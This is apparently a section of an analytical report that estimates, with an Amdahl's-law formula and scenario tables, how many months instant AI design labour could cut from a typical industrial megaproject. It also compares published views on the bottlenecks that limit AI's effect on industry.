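If designers worked instantly and everyone else kept today's pace, a typical megaproject would probably open about 11 months sooner (plausible range 7 to 16), which is 17% of a 66-month cycle. Even eliminating the whole front end and the wait for the first orders and drawings would save 30 months. Any further saving would have to come from faster manufacturing or construction.

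### The formula

Saving = (f × F + d × D) × (1 − 1/k)

F is the length of the front end in months, from the start of FEL 2 to the final investment decision (FID). D is the number of months after FID in which detailed engineering holds up the first major orders and construction drawings. f and d are the labour-bound shares of F and D. k is the design speed-up, so at k = 2 designers need half the time.

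Suppose F is 22 months, f is 0.4, D is 5 months and d is 0.5. The labour-bound time is then 8.8 months before FID plus 2.5 months after it, or 11.3 months. Doubling the designers' speed would save half of that time, and instant design would save all of it.

This is a version of Amdahl's law, a 1967 result from computing that limits the gain from speeding up one part of a job. If design labour accounts for a share p of the project's time and becomes k times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/k) times as fast. Here p is 17%, so even instant design labour would make the project only about 1.2 times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to AI-assisted work in general, and treats the new parts of a task as the ones AI can't speed up.

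In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) does this calculation for commercial aviation. He guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what slows the industry, so even perfect AI would speed it up by a factor of about 1.4. His estimate isn't based on data, and he calls the analysis simplistic. The 30% is higher than the 17% for a megaproject, but it covers more than design.

### When something else takes longer

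A phase can't become shorter than its longest chain of non-design work. Suppose permits take 18 of the 22 front-end months. With f at 0.4, the formula gives a saving of 8.8 months and a front end of 13.2 months, but the permits still take 18. The front-end saving is then at most 4 months, which reduces the total saving from 11.3 months to at most 6.5.

In general, the front-end saving is the smaller of f × F × (1 − 1/k) and F − P, where P is the length of the longest chain with no design work.

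The limit on the time saved is the same whether the design work comes before or after the permit. Instant design saves four months if engineers need that long to calculate the plant's emissions before the authority can start its 18-month review. It also saves four months if the owner applies on the first day and the engineers still have that much work left when the permit arrives.

After FID, the cap on the months saved depends on the site and the suppliers. If crews must spend four months building an access road before they can pour the critical foundations, faster design can save at most one of the five months in D.

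The cap is needed because people estimate f by counting the weeks in which designers were busy on the critical path. That count misses any permit or soil test running alongside that would have finished only a little earlier. The definition of labour-bound time already allows for such work, so an estimate that followed it would not need the cap.

### A low, a middle and a high case

These cases assume an unlimited speed-up and an F of 22 months, from Merrow's data. The other inputs are the earlier estimates of 3 to 8 months for D, 25–50% for f and 40–60% for d. The last row removes both periods completely.

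| Case | f | D | d | Saved before FID | Saved after FID | Total saved | Share of 66 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 3 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 10% |
| Middle | 0.4 | 5 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 2.5 | 11.3 | 17% |
| High | 0.5 | 8 | 0.6 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 15.8 | 24% |
| Ceiling | 1 | 8 | 1 | 22.0 | 8.0 | 30.0 | 45% |

The ceiling is useful for checking claims about faster design. Even at the ceiling, a typical megaproject would still take 36 months, so anyone who says AI design will complete one in two years must also be assuming faster deliveries or faster crews. The ceiling is not a forecast, since reaching it would require instant board meetings and soil tests.

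The low and high cases set every input to its extreme at once. Such a combination would be unlikely if the inputs were independent, but they probably aren't. An owner who is slow to approve drawings before FID is likely to be slow afterwards too, which lowers both f and d.

Changing one input of the middle case at a time shows where better information would help most:

| Input | Range | Months saved |
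|---|---|---|
| f | 0.25 to 0.5 | 8.0 to 13.5 |
| F | 15 to 25 months | 8.5 to 12.5 |
| D | 3 to 8 months | 10.3 to 12.8 |
| d | 0.4 to 0.6 | 10.8 to 11.8 |

The range for F covers both the 15% increase since the pandemic and the possibility that Merrow's figures overstate the front end. The labour-bound share of the front end, f, matters most but has the weakest evidence, because nobody has published a measurement of it. An owner will learn more by working out f from the records of two or three of its own projects than by refining its estimate of detailed engineering.

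### How fast is fast enough

Most of the saving comes from the first few multiples of speed. In the middle case:

| Speed-up (k) | Months saved | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 50% |
| 4 | 8.5 | 75% |
| 10 | 10.2 | 90% |
| 100 | 11.2 | 99% |
| Unlimited | 11.3 | 100% |

Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, assumes in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what powerful AI could achieve, that such AI would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. On a megaproject, working at 100 times human speed would save about one month more than working at 10 times.

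Human checking makes far more difference. In the formula, k is the speed-up of all the design work, including review, not just drawing. In the earlier example of piping and instrumentation diagrams, checking took two of the eight weeks. Instant drawing would still leave those two weeks, so k would be only 4, or 2 if checking took twice as long. An owner who insists on full human review of every drawing might therefore save 6 to 8 months instead of 11, however fast the AI is.

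The review can still be worthwhile, because an undetected error that delays startup by three months adds as much time as the checking does in the k = 4 case.

### If vendors, bidders and reviewers are also instant

Under the broad reading of free design labour, both labour-bound shares rise. The formula also needs another term, V, for the months that manufacturers spend on their own design after winning an order, if those months are on the critical path:

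Saving = f × F + d × D + V

In the invented ammonia plant, V is the three months that the manufacturer spends designing the compressor.

In the earlier breakdown of a front end, outside answers took 24% of the time. The low case assumes that a third of that time is office work, the middle case two thirds, and the high case all of it. These fractions, and the new values of d and V, are judgements.

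| Case | f | D | d | V | Total saved | Share of 66 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.33 | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 10.1 | 15% |
| Middle | 0.56 | 5 | 0.8 | 2 | 18.3 | 28% |
| High | 0.74 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 27.3 | 41% |
| Ceiling | 1 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 33.0 | 50% |

The middle case saves seven months more than under the narrow reading. An owner whose designers already work ten times faster would therefore gain much more from faster answers from vendors and authorities than from speeding up the designers further.

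The high case is hard to reach on a real project. A permit with a fixed period for public comment keeps f below 0.74. A manufacturer with a full order book could also quote two years for delivery, even if it sent its offer within an hour.

### Adding a line for reduced slip

The formula assumes that construction takes as long as it does today. Better design might also prevent some delays on site, but that saving has to be calculated separately.

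The average slip on large projects is 18%, according to Munshi of IPA in the same newsletter as Marton. Cutting it to the 4% of Merrow's best-prepared megaprojects would take about five months off a 44-month execution, as in the earlier estimate. The saving is 14% of the promised 37 months, because slip is measured against the promised schedule. Taking 14% of the actual 44 months would overstate the saving at six months.

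The three figures come from different samples. The 44 months is the median for megaprojects authorized, on average, around 2009. The 4% is the average for an especially well-prepared group of those megaprojects. The 18% comes from IPA's 2025 benchmarking of large projects, many of which may be smaller than megaprojects. Merrow doesn't give the average slip for his megaprojects, and if it was less than 18%, the gain would be smaller.

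Extra design accounts for only about one of the five months, with a range of zero to three. The middle case is then about 12 months with the extra line, or 19 months under the broad reading.

One of Munshi's results suggests that the line could be larger on understaffed projects. He classes a project as resource-limited if, for example, it has too few people, lacks a key function, or has an inexperienced project manager and engineering lead. When key people left such projects, schedule slip was more than 16% higher. On projects with enough resources, turnover made no difference to slip. If the 16% means percentage points, the extra slip is about six months on a promised schedule of 37 months.

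AI might prevent some of that loss by keeping a record of why an engineer who has left chose a certain pump. But some of the people who leave are project managers, and AI that only does design wouldn't replace them.

The extra design also takes time unless k is very large. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterpoint to Amdahl's law, in which people use a faster machine to solve a bigger problem instead of finishing sooner. If AI makes designers ten times as fast but the owner asks for three times as much design, the work goes only 3.3 times as fast as today and the saving falls from 10.2 months to 7.9. The extra design then adds 2.3 months before startup and saves perhaps one month on site, though the plant may also cost less. At a hundredfold speed-up, tripling the design adds only about a week, so very fast AI is more useful for improving a design than for finishing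 it sooner.

### Published views on what limits AI

The argument in Amodei's essay has the same structure as the formula, though the essay concentrates on health, neuroscience, economic development, governance and work rather than industrial plants. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task. He compares this to an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes.

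He says intelligence is limited by the speed of the outside world, missing data, and human constraints such as laws and habits. On an ammonia plant, examples of these limits are the time it takes to build a compressor, an unknown sulphur content in the gas, and a permit authority's comment period. He also says that a major project may have an "irreducible minimum" duration that more intelligence can't shorten.

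However, Amodei expects these limits to loosen over time, with intelligence "heavily bottlenecked" at first but increasingly able to get around the other factors. In biology, a new kind of experiment could make some animal tests unnecessary. Similarly, a sensor survey might replace most soil borings in plant design. A shorter soil investigation would reduce F, which the formula holds constant.

*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical response to Amodei's essay, argues that he doesn't go far enough and doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks. That is a fair point about the long run, but an owner planning a plant now needs to know which bottleneck will shrink and by how much.

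Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical about the pace. In a guide to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they say that better AI won't by itself overcome the barriers to using it, because many of the limits lie outside the AI system. They expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even if progress is fast, since organizations and laws have to change too. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernizing it. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories, which also required companies to reorganize.

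On a plant, this would mean a low f. Suppose an owner reviews the design at three monthly meetings, and the engineers draw between meetings. If AI finishes each round in a day but the owner keeps the same meeting dates, the process still takes three months. So f is close to zero, even though it looked like 100% because the engineers were busy throughout.

Learning from mistakes could also be slow. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra describes Narayanan's view that products such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before developers can improve them, and that people may not want to be the test subjects. If developers had to test a design tool on finished plants, they would get the first results after four or five years. Records from existing plants could shorten that wait, if their owners agreed to share them.

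Economists have modelled the same disagreement formally. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes work by Jones, and by Jones and Tonetti, in which steps that are hard to improve ("weak links") hold back growth even after AI has automated other work in production and research. It also describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks and works out when human labour remains necessary. People who expect very fast growth dispute that assumption.

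### Fast growth with slow plants

*The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, argues that AI could make industry grow much faster than it does today. A recent calculation by Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, supports this view. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he uses US government tables from 2017 of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes the time it takes to build things.

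Binder assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work and robots that can do the physical work. In his example, a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. Free design labour is a much smaller change, because people would still do the welding, crane driving and machining. Binder also expects the economy's first doubling to take several years, since the robots and the tools to make them don't exist yet.

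His forecast doesn't require each plant to open much sooner. An economy can grow quickly by building many plants at the same time. For a rough check, suppose that output would double every year if new capital worked immediately, but each investment takes L years to start producing. Ignoring wear, the growth rate g then satisfies:

g = 0.69 × e^(−gL)

With a two-year delay between spending and completion, output doubles every 24 months. An owner spends the average dollar on a megaproject about halfway through a 44-month execution, or 22 months before completion, which gives a doubling time of about 23 months. Binder's doubling time of well under two years is compatible with slow megaprojects because his economy also contains machine tools and robots, which take much less time to build than an oil refinery.

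The same distinction matters for Binder's reply to the bottleneck argument. He says that if humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. That is reasonable for an economy's total output, but it doesn't help one ammonia plant open sooner, because 20 soil laboratories can test 20 sites at once but can't finish a nine-week test in three days.

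Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the case for an economy that doubles every week. It describes three phases: AI-directed human labour, then machines that can reproduce themselves, then manufacturing with atomic precision. Plants that take years to build could not support weekly doubling, so the later phases would have to replace them entirely. For an owner who will reach a final investment decision in the next few years, only AI-directed human labour is close enough to consider.

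### If AI changes the plant or directs the crews

The most serious objection to the calculation is that AI would do more than draw the same plant faster. It might choose a design that is quicker to build, repeat a standard plant, or direct the construction. Amodei similarly objects to treating AI in biology as just a tool for analysing data when it could run the whole research process.

In the ammonia plant's schedule, instant design moves the compressor's first run from month 25 to month 22. A different design could save another six months. The AI might compare hundreds of layouts and find one with two smaller standard compressors, which manufacturers can deliver in 12 months instead of 18. The foundations would be ready in month 11, the compressors would arrive in month 12, and the crew would finish installing them in month 16.

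None of those six months appears in f, F, d or D, because they come from the equipment's delivery time. Engineers can already choose two smaller machines, but they often don't because one large machine is usually cheaper to buy and run. The AI would help most where nobody had time to examine the faster option.

A standard plant repeats an existing design, which removes most of the design work before FID. Instant design would already have removed that work, so the additional saving comes after FID. An owner who already knows which compressor it needs, and reorders it from the same manufacturer without new bids, can save all five months of D instead of 2.5. The manufacturer also doesn't have to design the machine again, which saves another three months in the ammonia example. Together, these changes save 5.5 months more than instant design alone.

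Owners can lose this gain by changing a standard design. Merrow says builders of nuclear plants re-engineered almost everything even when they used standard designs. If design is free, owners may ask for more changes, and every change to a standard plant can require a new compressor specification.

Using AI to direct construction would affect the 39 months of execution that remain after D. Each 10% cut in that time would save 3.9 months, so AI would have to cut it by 29% to save the same 11.3 months as instant design.

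| What AI does | Input that changes | Extra months saved in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses equipment with shorter delivery | Rest of execution | 6 |
| Repeats a standard plant | F, D and V | 5.5 |
| Directs the crews | Rest of execution | 3.9 for each 10% cut |

(The savings overlap, so the rows don't add up. A standard compressor, for example, may arrive sooner partly because the manufacturer has already designed it.)

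According to Munshi, large projects have lost about 20% of their execution speed over two decades, which suggests that there is room for such gains. If a project that now takes 55 months regained that speed, it would take 44 months, saving about as much time as the middle case.

With today's technology, build times vary even more for computing facilities. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says the Colossus supercomputer took 122 days to complete, compared with a more typical one to two years. Meta's much larger Hyperion data centre has a lead time of four to five years. Builders can also put up a large data centre in phases, with several buildings in progress at once. That is harder at a chemical plant, where one missing compressor can keep the rest of the plant from running.

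The objection is therefore correct that AI could save more than 11 months in total, or even more than the 30-month ceiling. But savings from faster deliveries or site work don't change the estimate for free design labour, and claiming them requires evidence that AI has shortened either one. So far delivery times have lengthened, from 18 months to 24 for some equipment in Mishra's anecdotal figures. Until that changes, these gains are better added as separate lines with their own assumptions than included by raising f.

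### Common errors

Several mistakes produce estimates that look reasonable but are far too high or too low:

- Adding phases that overlap. Someone who adds all 12 months of detailed engineering to the 22-month front end will conclude that design takes 34 months, or 52% of the cycle. Only about five of the 12 months belong in D.
- Reading a share of cost as a share of time. The front end of the $5 billion example plant costs 4% of the total. Applying that percentage to 66 months gives 2.6 months, when the front end may take 22. Marton's finding that well-defined projects at existing sites spend 8–9% of their cost on definition doesn't show how many months the work takes either.
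- Counting years on hold as design. Company A, the deepwater oil producer, took 62 months from discovery to FID. Multiplying all of them by an f of 0.4 gives a saving of 25 months, almost three times the 8.8 months in the middle case. F should start when FEL 2 starts, and leave out any period in which the owner had stopped the work.
- Applying the speed-up of one task to the whole phase. In the earlier example, cutting process simulation by 69% saved only two weeks of a 96-week front end. The value of k should be an average for all the design work on the critical path, weighted by the time each task takes.
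- Counting early orders twice. If an owner orders the compressor during FEED, D should be smaller, and writing the specification instantly saves time only if FID was waiting for it.
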